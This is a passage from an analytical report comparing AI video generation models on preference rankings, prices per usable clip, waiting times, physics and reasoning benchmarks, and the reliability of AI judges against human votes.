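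ORAV's main ranking uses the 350 tasks that all five models completed, and counting missing clips as losses gives the same order. The two Seedance models delivered clips for about 95% of the tasks, the fewest of any model, while Kling delivered all of them. Seedance's lead over Kling was far too large for that 5% difference to reverse.

It mattered much more in the test of coding agents, where Diao and colleagues calculated the average quality score both ways. These were the top five agents by the quality of the videos they delivered:

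| Agent | Videos delivered, of 239 | Score for delivered videos (rank) | Score with missing videos as zero (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 4.13 (1) | 4.11 (1) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 239 | 4.07 (2) | 4.07 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 232 | 4.00 (3) | 3.88 (4) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 184 | 3.99 (4) | 3.07 (7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 236 | 3.96 (5) | 3.91 (3) |

Gemini 4 Argon fell from fourth to seventh because it failed to deliver 55 videos, which each scored 0. That is harsh on a scale that starts at 1, since a missing video ranks below the worst possible finished one. But scoring each missing video 1 would raise Gemini's average only to 3.30, and it would still be seventh.

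How much a failure should count depends on its cause. Across all nine agents, 224 videos were missing, 169 of them because the agent started its final render too late, rendered too slowly or never started. Another 45 renders stalled, all run by Gemini 4 Argon or Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 33 of those cases, the agent's program froze because it never read the error messages from the video software. Some of the slower agents finished more videos when they had more time, so the zeros partly reflect the one-hour limit. A user with no deadline could rerun such a task and might well get a video, whereas a request that breaks a service's rules will usually be refused again.

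## How should price and waiting time enter the comparison?

In June 2026, a minute of video cost $30 from OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and $4.20 from xAI's Grok Imagine Video. Sora cost about seven times as much, but voters liked the two about equally. For text-to-video with sound, Artificial Analysis gave Sora 1,072 points and Grok 1,078, each with a margin of error of 9 points.

Users often need several attempts to get a clip they can keep, and a lower price lets them make more attempts for the same money. The better buy is the model with the lower cost per clip kept. That cost depends on the price per attempt, the share of clips that are good enough, and the time people spend waiting for clips and checking them.

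### What does a minute of video cost?

Prices are hard to compare because developers bill in different units. The simplest method is to charge by the second. OpenAI's *Sora 2* documentation page lists $0.10 a second, and its *Sora 2 Pro* page lists $0.30 at 720p, $0.50 at a middle resolution and $0.70 at 1080p. OpenAI shut both models down on 24 September.

ByteDance bills by the token, a unit that grows with the size and length of the clip. For Seedance 2.0 Fast, OpenRouter's *Video Generation Models* gives the formula

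tokens = height × width × seconds × 24 / 1,024.

A 5-second clip at 720p therefore uses 108,000 tokens. The newer Seedance 2.5 Flash costs $7 per million tokens (葉, 2026, *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成*), so that clip costs $0.76. The same clip would cost $1.16 on the full Seedance 2.5, at $10.70 per million tokens.

Other companies sell credits. Runway charges 12 credits, or $0.12, per second for Gen-4.5, according to CometAPI, which resells access to models. Ten seconds of PixVerse V6 video at 1080p with sound costs 230 credits, but invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026) found no official rate for converting PixVerse credits into dollars. Some providers charge a flat fee per clip, according to Renaud's *AI Video API Pricing in 2026* (2026), so a longer clip costs less per second.

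Higher resolution usually costs more. Sora 2 Pro's rate was higher at 1080p than at 720p, almost in proportion to the number of pixels. Google charges the same for Veo 3.1 at either resolution, but adding sound doubles the rate from $0.20 to $0.40 a second. Reference inputs can cost extra, as with MiniMax H3.

A listed price can therefore change a lot when only the settings have changed. On Artificial Analysis, Seedance 2.0 went from $9.07 a minute in August to $22.45 in October. The August entry was for 720p, and moving to 1080p would by itself raise the price to $20.41. MiniMax H3 seemed to get cheaper, falling from $7.80 to $4.80, but the old price matches invideo's figure for 2K video and the new one is for 768p. The price of Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) halved from $20.16 to $10.08 under the same name. That may have been a real cut, or Artificial Analysis may have stopped including an option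 such as voice control.

The seven-fold price gap between Sora and Grok also depends on the resolution. Sora's $30 a minute matches OpenAI's price for its middle resolution. At 720p, the highest resolution Grok offered, Sora would have cost $18 a minute, or about four times as much as Grok.

### Score and price side by side

The newest ranking with scores and prices for a wide range of models is Artificial Analysis's list for image-to-video with sound, version 1.1, from 26 October 2026. These are 12 of its 23 models:

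| Model | Score | Price per minute | Price of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | $4.80 | $0.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | $2.55 | $0.43 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | $34.12 | $5.69 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,132 | $9.12 | $1.52 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | $22.45 | $3.74 |
| FLUX 3 | 1,086 | $17.40 | $2.90 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,067 | $15.00 | $2.50 |
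| HappyHorse-1.1 | 1,061 | $10.80 | $1.80 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,028 | $24.00 | $4.00 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1,000 | $10.08 | $1.68 |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | 967 | $3.90 | $0.65 |

The table has no waiting times because Artificial Analysis doesn't time models that generate sound.

FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 had the same score, but Seedance cost 13 times as much. Resolution explains part of this, since FLUX 3 Max was ranked at 720p and Seedance's price appears to be for 1080p. At 720p, Seedance would cost about $13.90 a minute, which is still more than five times FLUX's price.

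Across all 22 models with a price, the rank correlation between price and score was only about 0.28, where 1 would mean that more expensive models always ranked higher and 0 would mean no relationship. With so few models, that could easily be chance. In June's text-to-video ranking, however, the correlation was 0.76. That list had several cheap, weak models at the bottom, and the correlation excluded its two leaders because they had no listed price. Price can help a buyer tell a very weak model from a good one, but it is little help in predicting which of the best models people will prefer.

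### Finding the models worth paying for

A model is worth considering unless another model is at least as good on both price and score and better on at least one. You can find the models worth considering by sorting the list from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that scores higher than everything cheaper. These models form the "Pareto line" on the chart in Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons*.

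In June, six of the 20 models with a price passed this test for text-to-video with sound:

| Model | Price per minute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes-Video-V2.0 | $0.30 | 887 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | $2.40 | 976 |
| Grok Imagine Video | $4.20 | 1,078 |
| Sora 2 (December) | $6.00 | 1,080 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $9.00 | 1,089 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | $16.80 | 1,099 |

Some of these places depend on score gaps that could be due to chance. Sora 2 beat Grok by two points, far less than the margin of error on the gap, which is about 13 points here. If a more expensive model has to lead by more than that margin, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast drop out. Kling stays in, but it costs four times as much as Grok, and its 21-point lead means it wins only 53 votes in 100 against Grok.

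By October, only two models passed for image-to-video with sound. FLUX 3 Max was the cheapest on the list, and only MiniMax H3 scored higher, by two points. A buyer who cared only about price and score had no reason to pay more than $2.55 a minute. Many buyers also need something else, such as 1080p or a 30-second clip, and should remove the models that can't provide it before sorting the list.

Comparing a model's price with that of a single expensive rival is less informative. 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) puts the price of Sand.ai's MAGI-2 at less than a sixth of Seedance 2.5's. At October's 1080p price for Seedance, that could be any price below $5.69 a minute, so MAGI-2 could still cost more than H3 or FLUX 3 Max.

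### What does a usable clip cost?

The price of an attempt is p, the cost of the time someone spends reviewing it is r, and the acceptance rate, a, is the share of clips the user keeps. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the user needs 1/a attempts on average and pays p + r for each. A usable clip then costs

(p + r) / a.

*Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026) uses a simpler version, the list price times the number of attempts. That leaves out reviewing, which can cost more than the video.

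At June's prices, ten seconds cost $0.70 from Grok and $5.00 from Sora 2 Pro. Grok is cheaper per usable clip if its acceptance rate, as a share of Sora's, is above

(0.70 + r) / (5.00 + r).

| Cost of reviewing each attempt | Grok's acceptance rate must exceed | If Sora's rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 14% of Sora's | 8% |
| $2 | 39% of Sora's | 23% |
| $10 | 71% of Sora's | 43% |

The price of a video matters less when the reviewer's time costs more. At $30 an hour, two dollars pays for four minutes of work. A hobbyist who doesn't mind watching failed clips can use the cheap model even if it rarely succeeds, but a studio with a director waiting to approve each shot needs a model that usually succeeds.

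The formula is too optimistic when some prompts are much harder than others. A model that succeeds half the time on every prompt needs two attempts per usable clip. If it succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, its overall success rate is still 50%, but it needs an average of 5.6 attempts because the hard prompts take ten each. A model's results can vary widely between prompts. In tests on OpenRouter's *SpaceXSI*, a page about Grok Imagine Video, the model tied for first of 28 on a prompt for a ball bouncing down an upward-moving escalator, but came 27th on one for a traffic light that had to change from red to green to amber. Rerunning the second prompt may waste money, and the user might do better to switch models.

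Producers of AI short dramas already make a similar choice. They told 光锥智能 that they grade their scripts and use the strongest models only for the best ones.

### Why the votes don't give an acceptance rate

A preference score only compares models with one another. Because voters pick the better clip even when neither is usable, two models that split their head-to-head votes evenly would have the same scores whether both produce usable clips 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

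An arena could get closer by asking voters, after each choice, whether they would keep each clip. The annotators in *TasteRoute* judged whether clips were acceptable, but they followed shared rules, which may be stricter or looser than a particular customer's standards.

The few published acceptance rates are rough. The brokerage estimate for Seedance 2.0 is up to 90%, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. A difference that large could greatly change the cost of a usable clip. Suppose one model costs $5.00 per attempt and has a 90% acceptance rate, while another costs $0.70 and has a 20% rate. If reviewing were free, a usable clip would cost $5.56 from the first model and $3.50 from the second. If reviewing cost $2 per attempt, a usable clip would cost $7.78 from the first and $13.50 from the second.

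A strict test can give a very different rate. None of the clips in The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) showed the requested dance.

WaveSpeedAI's *Best AI Video Generator 2026* (2026) advises comparing the effective cost after failed generations, not the list price. Buyers can measure the acceptance rate on their own prompts, but they need more than a handful of runs. Three usable clips out of three are compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 29%. With 24 usable clips out of 40, the range is roughly 45% to 75%, which is narrow enough to choose between generators whose prices differ seven-fold.

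### Several cheap clips against one expensive clip

For the price of one ten-second clip from Sora 2 Pro, a user could have made seven with Grok. If the two models are equally good clip for clip, each of the eight clips is equally likely to be the best. A Grok clip would therefore be the favourite in 87.5% of cases, although voters who saw one clip from each model were evenly split.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a general version of this. If all the randomness in the votes came from differences between runs, choosing the best of k clips would multiply a model's strength by k and add 400 × log₁₀(k) points to its score:

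| Clips for the price of one | Points gained, at most | Chance of beating an equally good model's single clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 67% |
| 5 | 280 | 83% |
| 7 | 338 | 87.5% |

The real gain is smaller, because a model that always misspells shop signs will misspell them in all seven clips. But the gain could still be far larger than most leads at the top of a ranking.

Someone also has to review the extra clips. If each review costs $2, the $7.00 that pays for one reviewed Sora clip pays for only two reviewed Grok clips, and Grok's advantage falls from 87.5% to 67%.

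Current arenas show one attempt from each model, which is a reasonable way to measure the quality of a typical clip. A ranking that gave each model the same budget would need a person to choose each model's best clip before anyone voted, and different people would choose differently. It would also go out of date with every price change. Google's 30% cut in November would have let Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash enter ten clips for the price of seven from its predecessor, even without any improvement in the model. A separate ranking at, for example, $1 and $5 per prompt would still be useful to buyers, and Artificial Analysis could try one with its existing evaluators.

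Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 a second at 720p, and users can save money by making drafts at a lower resolution and enlarging only the one they approve, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). If d is the price of a draft and u is the price of enlarging it, a usable clip costs (d + r)/a + u. For example, if drafts cost $0.20, enlargement costs $0.50, the acceptance rate a is 25% and r is zero, a usable clip costs $1.30. Making every attempt at the full price of $0.70 would raise that to $2.80. The saving disappears if enlarged clips often have faults that weren't visible in the draft.

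### How long is the wait?

Artificial Analysis measures generation time from when it sends a request until it has downloaded the clip, including any time spent in a queue. For text-to-video, it sends the same random prompt to every model every two hours and reports the median over three days, or about 36 runs. It counts only successful runs, so failures don't increase a model's reported time.

*xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives these averages from Artificial Analysis, from early 2026:

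| Model | Time per clip | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39 seconds | – |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89 seconds | $4.20, silent |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 110 seconds | $4.20 |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167 seconds | – |
| Sora 2 Pro | 448 seconds | $30.00 |

Sora, the most expensive model, was also the slowest, taking about four times as long as Grok to make a clip. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour and who sits idle during the wait, waiting adds about $0.92 to the cost of each Grok clip and $3.74 to each Sora clip. If reviewing a clip costs another $2, including the wait lowers the acceptance rate Grok needs to match Sora's cost per accepted clip from 39% to 34% of Sora's rate. Someone who does other things while a batch of clips generates can ignore the wait.

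These times go out of date quickly. In late November, OpenRouter gave a median of 23 seconds for Grok Imagine Video, about a fifth of the earlier figure. The clips may have been shorter, since OpenRouter's listed speed implies about five seconds of video per request, and the service may also have become faster.

Waiting time can depend more on demand than on the model's speed. When ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to all users of its Jimeng service, queues soon reached 8 to 10 hours, and some people waited 24, DoNews reported in July. In April, Jimeng began selling a fast lane at 210 credits for a 15-second clip. One creator calculated that a clip of that length had cost about 0.65 yuan before that spring's price changes and up to 5.03 yuan afterwards, including the fast lane. The model's score couldn't reflect these waits or prices, because voters are shown stored clips.

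### Discounts and free clips

Some quoted prices last only a few weeks. Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 Preview at a promotional price starting at 0.09 yuan a second, while its regular rate for developers animating an image at 720p was about 0.6 yuan, according to 光锥智能. The two rates may cover different settings, but a studio that budgeted a series at the first rate could pay nearly seven times as much. Kling offered its higher-tier members 20% off from April to the end of June. A subscription can also become more expensive without a change in the fee. Jimeng, for example, cut its top members' monthly allowance from 15,000 credits to 6,160.

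Free or bundled access hides the price of a clip. Anyone with a Google account can make 10 clips a month with Veo 3.1 in Google Vids, according to RCTV, and X includes Grok Imagine in its paid plans. Arena's visitors don't pay for their clips either, so someone who would never spend $5 on a clip can still vote for a $5 clip, and that vote counts the same as a vote for a 40-cent clip.

Hiding prices from voters is right for a ranking of quality, since visible prices would probably sway them just as brand names do. But people who would happily accept a slightly worse clip for a tenth of the price can't express that in their votes, so readers have to take price into account themselves.

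### Running an open model

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell versions of it at their own prices. In Artificial Analysis's November ranking of open-weight models for text-to-video with sound, MiniMax H3 had 1,159 points and cost $4.80 a minute. Pika H3 Flex, evidently based on it, had 1,124 points and cost $2.10. At those scores, Pika's version would win about 45 of every 100 votes against the original, for less than half the price. But another company's version can also cost more without scoring higher. Hyperflow H3 cost $9.00 a minute and scored 13 points below MiniMax's own service for image-to-video, a gap within the margins of error.

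Users can also run an open model themselves. They then pay for hardware by the hour, whether or not it is generating anything, so a minute of video costs

hourly cost of the hardware × hours needed per minute of video / share of the time in use.

Suppose a rented server costs $20 an hour and needs ten minutes to generate one minute of video. If it runs constantly, the video costs $3.33 a minute, less than the $4.80 for MiniMax's service. If it is busy only a quarter of the time, the cost rises to $13.33. It has to be in use about 69% of the time to match MiniMax's price, not counting the wages of whoever maintains it.

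A model's size determines what hardware it needs. Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 needs about 14 GB of graphics memory, which some gaming computers have. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, it would need 480 GB, or six 80 GB data-centre processors, just to hold the parameters. If Sand.ai releases the weights as planned, most people will still have to pay someone else to run the model.

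## Do other tests and AI judges agree with the votes?

A blind vote produces a winner even when both clips are wrong. In January 2026, The Markup published a test of 36 dance videos, none of which showed the dance requested. One of the models tested, Google's Veo 3.1, shared first place on Arena that month.

Other evidence can help show whether people prefer clips that are correct, and whether software can predict which clips people will prefer. The answers could differ, because an AI judge that predicted votes perfectly would not mark down a clip for showing the wrong dance if voters didn't.

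### Thirty-six clips and no correct dance

The Markup's reporters wrote nine prompts for traditional and popular dances, including the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, folklórico and TikTok dances. Some prompts only named the dance, while others described the movements, to test whether the descriptions helped. The reporters had ChatGPT edit the prompts using OpenAI's guide for Sora 2. They ran each prompt once, at default settings, on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3.

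A reviewer, with a second reviewer's help where needed, marked each clip pass or fail on six questions: whether the main figure danced at all, whether it did the right dance, whether it kept the same appearance, whether it moved as a human body can, whether the setting matched the prompt, and whether the camera did. Dancers who knew the cultural dances checked those clips, and the reporters compared the pop dances with YouTube videos.

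The figure danced in 35 of the 36 clips but never performed the requested dance. Eleven clips also had faults in movement or appearance, such as sudden changes in clothing. A choreographer called Veo's clip of a Horton dance "staggeringly lifelike", although it lacked the movement the prompt asked for. A voter who didn't know the Horton technique would have had no reason to mark it down.

The test can't rank the four models, because they all scored zero on the main question. Each was tested on only nine clips, so its true success rate could be as high as 34%. The result is also nearly a year old. Newer models may do better, but their higher preference scores don't show that they can generate the Macarena.

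### Does the ball land in the right place?

Physics is easier to check than dance because an experiment has a known outcome. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from 2025, compares each generated clip with film of a real experiment. VideoPhy-2, from the same year, tests whether clips of actions look physically plausible, which is still a matter of judgement.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes and corrects the second benchmark. The benchmark has 66 experiments with falling objects, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. An image-to-video model gets a frame from three seconds into the film and a description of the set-up, and has to generate the next five seconds. Software measures how well the movement in the generated clip overlaps with the movement in the real film, and how much the pixels differ.

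Even two takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so the corrected score uses the second take as its standard:

score = ¼ × [min(1, E_real/E_gen) + Σ min(1, O_gen/O_real)].

E is the pixel error and O is the overlap in movement, both measured against the first take. "Gen" means the generated clip and "real" means the second take. The sum covers three kinds of overlap: where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A clip scores 1, or 100 on the published scale, if it matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

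Current research models score far below that. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports October scores between 29 and 44 for image-to-video models with extra physics training. One of them scored 36 with the ordinary prompts and 44 with longer ones, which moved it from second place to first.

Rankings from physics tests can also depend on details of the test design. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts in 69 of the original benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected these faults, adapted the prompts to each model and changed the scoring formula. The old and new rankings of six models had a Kendall correlation of 0.46 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order), so about four of the 15 pairs switched order.

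### Do the preferred models obey physics?

On one recent test, the models that voters preferred also moved objects more accurately. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) gave eight models the first frame of a computer simulation and a short description of the motion, such as an object falling, an object bouncing or a ball hitting a row of three others. Because the frames came from a simulator, they knew exactly where every object should go.

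Four of the models also appear in Artificial Analysis's October ranking of image-to-video with sound:

| Model | Preference score | Error in 3D path (lower is better) | Similarity of frames (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 2.02 | 0.735 |
| Grok Imagine | 1,067 | 2.30 | 0.901 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,028 | 2.47 | 0.879 |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.912 |

The preference scores and the path errors put the four models in the same order. This is only modest evidence, because two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the two tests may have used different versions of Grok. The paths were also poor in absolute terms. An error of 2 means that objects were typically off by twice the distance they should have travelled, although part of that could come from estimating depth from a flat picture.

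Agreement with the votes also depends on the measure. Seedance 2.0 did best of the four on six of Jain and Wu's ten measures and worst on two, including whole-frame similarity. Across all eight models, those with higher frame similarity tended to have less accurate object paths. A clip can match most of the pixels in a scene even if its one moving object goes the wrong way.

Puzzle tests support the votes less well. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* has 100 test tasks, with five examples of each, and nearly all have a single right answer. In one, a dot has to move through a maze, collect a key and take it to the door of the same colour. A program gives 30% of the marks for moving through the maze, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the door and 10% for doing these in the right order.

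People scored 0.974 overall, compared with 0.546 for Sora 2 and 0.480 for Veo 3.1. Kling 2.6 scored 0.369, about the same as the open model Wan 2.2, at 0.371. Yet the seven annotators in the WorldJen study by Inbasekar and colleagues preferred a version of Kling 2.6 to Wan 2.2 by 54 points, or about 58 votes in 100. WorldJen used ordinary text-to-video prompts, so Kling could well be better than Wan at those without being better at mazes.

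Extra training on puzzles raised Wan's score from 0.371 to 0.685, higher than any commercial model in the test. Wan improved even on kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data. Its total on VBench, an automatic test of general video quality, hardly changed, from 0.882 to 0.884. A model can therefore get much better at producing the right outcome while its score for general quality stays almost the same.

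None of these tests covers the models that led the preference rankings in November, so whether those models are also the most accurate is unknown.

### How software turns a clip into a score

The original VBench scores each quality separately. For consistency, it measures how much the subject and background change between frames. For smoothness, it estimates how the picture moves from one frame to the next. It then puts the scores on a common scale and takes a weighted average. A nearly still clip does well on consistency and smoothness, and the score for amount of movement counts only half as much as the others.

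VBench-2.0, from 2025, relies mainly on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures or video as well as text. The generator under test makes 3,209 clips from 1,013 fixed prompts. The vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the clips, and these answers determine a score for each quality, such as human anatomy or mechanics. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that such models tend to answer "yes" unless a fault is obvious, which pushes most generators' scores towards the top of the scale.

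Inbasekar and colleagues compared VBench with their annotators' votes on six models. VBench ordered 11 of the 15 pairs as people did, while guessing would get 7.5 right on average. It ranked Hunyuan 1.5 second, although people ranked it fifth. The smoothness scores ran only from 0.969 to 0.987, so tiny differences could decide the order. But the researchers were promoting a rival benchmark, and six of the seven measures they used came from the original VBench. The physics questions in VBench-2.0 work only with its own prompts, so this comparison didn't test them.

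A trained preference model gives each clip its own Bradley–Terry strength. Training fits the gaps between these strengths to people's recorded choices, and the model can then score clips that nobody has voted on. Developers also use such models to tune generators. A model's scores aren't a fair test of a generator tuned with it, because the generator may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

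Inbasekar and colleagues built a simple version by fitting weights to AI scores for 16 qualities. It predicted the winner in 62.6% of 1,043 votes not used in the fitting. Their annotators agreed with each other on 66.9% of choices, so even a program that always picked the more popular clip would be right at most 79% of the time. The model therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over guessing.

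Following the prompt had the largest fitted weight, at 0.264, while physical mechanics had only 0.058. Inbasekar and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual weights. They also told annotators to judge faithfulness to the prompt and disregard visual polish, so votes from Arena's visitors might produce quite different weights.

### An AI judge that matched the human ranking

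An AI judge can compare two clips directly, as in ORAV, or score each clip separately, as in WorldJen. For each of 50 prompts, WorldJen had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write ten questions on each quality that applied. The model then looked at frames from each clip and answered every question with a score from 1 to 5. The clip with the higher average won the comparison, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the wins into points.

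The human ranking came from 2,696 votes by seven annotators on the same clips. Inbasekar and colleagues also ran the AI judge a second time:

| Model | People | AI judge, first run | AI judge, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,614 | 1,652 | 1,640 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1,572 | 1,628 | 1,596 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,518 | 1,509 | 1,520 |
| LTX-2 | 1,479 | 1,504 | 1,439 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 1,462 | 1,433 | 1,468 |
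| Wan 2.1 (small version) | 1,355 | 1,274 | 1,337 |

On its first run, the judge ranked all six models in the same order as people did (a Spearman rank correlation of 1.00). On its second run, with the same clips and questions, LTX-2 lost 65 points and fell below Hunyuan.

### Why a correlation of 1.00 proves so little

Spearman's correlation compares each model's place in two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

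where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. The human votes in WorldJen form three groups: two strong models, three middling ones and one weak one. Suppose a judge can recognise the groups but orders the models within each at random. Its correlation with the human ranking will average 0.86 and can't fall below 0.71. One time in 12, it will be a perfect 1.00.

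Inbasekar and colleagues therefore interpret their result as agreement on the groups only. The result still shows that the AI judge can distinguish a strong generator from a weak one, which helps a developer check whether a new version is seriously broken.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* reports a correlation above 0.9 between its scoring programs and human choices over nine models. This figure needs the same caution, because if the models fell into three groups of three, a judge that could only distinguish the groups would average a correlation of 0.90. Annotators were also asked which clip better completed the task, so their choices are evidence about correctness more than taste.

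The leaders on public rankings are much closer together than these groups. In October, the top six models for image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis were within 19 points of one another. WorldJen's AI scores had margins of error of about ±60 points. Cutting those to ±15 would take about 16 times as many prompts, or 800. More prompts would reduce only the error due to chance. If the AI judge's bias added 20 points to one model's score, a larger test would not remove them.

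### Where AI judges go wrong

AI judges that see two clips together often favour the first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had a Gemini model compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The AI edit won 62.1% of comparisons averaged over both orders. Its win rate was 17.7 percentage points higher than this average when it came first (about 80%) and 17.7 points lower when it came second (about 44%). Repeating the test in the same order gave consistent answers, so repetition wouldn't have revealed this bias.

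This bias varies by judge. In *PlaylistEval*, where judges compared written answers about videos, the strongest judge picked the same position after a swap 14.8% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the weakest. *AesRM* (2026), a preference model trained to judge how videos look, did so for under 20% of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the effect on a ranking but doubles the number of comparisons. WorldJen avoids the problem by scoring clips one at a time.

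A judge may also favour models related to it. The best measurements of this bias come from text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 pairings of judges with related models and found a bias of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of them. The largest bias was GPT-5's preference for answers from an older GPT-4.

*UniVBench* (2026) argues that this can't happen when a vision-language model judges a video generator, since the two have different designs and training data. Those differences make the bias less likely, but Google makes both Gemini and Veo and could have trained them on some of the same videos. WorldJen allows a rough check. On 20 prompts, Gemini put Veo 68 points ahead of Kling, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it 82 points ahead. Gemini therefore showed no sign of favouring Google's model, though such a small difference between the two judges could hide a modest bias.

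AI judges can also miss errors in movement because they usually see only some of the frames. In WorldJen, the judge scores motion from about 12 frames in roughly the first two seconds. If a ski pole passes through the skier's arm in the fourth second, the motion score can't reflect it. To check whether objects vanish, the judge gets 16 frames from the whole clip, or one every half second in an eight-second video, so it can miss a brief fault that occurs between two frames.

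More frames wouldn't solve everything. In one example from *UniVBench*, people noticed that someone was cutting a cucumber sideways, which didn't match the slices on the board. The judge missed this but noticed that the cucumber's skin lacked the wrinkles and white dots of the reference picture, which people ignored.

### ByteDance tests its own model

Developers also run their own tests, which can be far more detailed than a public vote. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports results from SeedVideoBench 2.0, which the company built with experts from the media industry. Automatic tools measure the more objective qualities, such as how stable the movement is. Professionals from advertising and game production judge subjective qualities, such as storytelling and beauty, without knowing which model made the clip.

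For text-to-video, the test gives scores from 1 to 5 for movement, looks, following the prompt, sound quality, matching sound to picture, and following instructions about sound. Seedance 2.0 came first on all six. Three of the scores are shown here beside the public rankings:

| Model | Movement | Following the prompt | Sound quality | Arena, 8 April | Artificial Analysis, June, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
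| Seedance 2.0 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 1,450 | 1,211 |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.74 | Not in top five | 1,093 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 1,371 | 1,089 (Fast) |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.76 | 1,364 | 1,072 |

All three sources put Seedance 2.0 first among these models, so ByteDance's main result has independent support. They differ on second place. In ByteDance's test, Kling 3.0 came second among these four on three of the six measures, and Sora 2 Pro came second on the other three. On Arena, Veo 3.1 was second and Kling wasn't in the top five, either because voters liked it less or because Arena hadn't yet ranked it. Artificial Analysis put Kling second, though only four points ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast. The difference between ByteDance's results and Arena's is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance distorted its results.

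ByteDance Seed also reports the share of clips that were usable, meaning they scored 3 or more. For Seedance 2.0, 98% of clips were usable for movement, 96% for looks and 85% for following the prompt, so between 79% and 85% must have been usable on all three. The same calculation gives 33% to 59% for Kling 3.0. These figures would be very useful to a buyer if they came from someone other than the seller.

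### What outsiders would need to check the result

ByteDance, which sells Seedance, chose the prompts, the measures and the judges. Blind judging prevents experts from favouring Seedance by name, but it can't correct for prompts that suit Seedance. Four of the 17 sound categories are specifically Chinese, including dialects and opera. Those categories are reasonable for a company with many Chinese customers, and they don't explain the whole lead, since Seedance also scored 4.17 for sound quality in English, against 3.17 for Kling.

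A subtler problem is that a developer can use its own test to improve its model. ByteDance had evaluators try to tell Seedance's clips from real footage, and used the results to tune the look of the model's videos. This is sensible product development, but rivals could not tune their models to the same evaluators.

If ByteDance published every prompt and clip, including its rivals' clips, other people could judge the clips blind and see whether Seedance still won. They could also recalculate the scores without the Chinese categories, check whether each rival had run at suitable settings, and rerun the prompts to see whether ByteDance's clips were typical. Inbasekar and colleagues released their prompts, videos, AI scores and votes, so anyone can repeat their calculations or try a different judge.

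A company could release each set of prompts only after replacing it, so that developers can't train on prompts still in use. Artificial Analysis, for example, could release the prompts it retires. The clips are also worth keeping because OpenAI has shut down Sora 2, and nobody can generate new clips to check the model's old scores.
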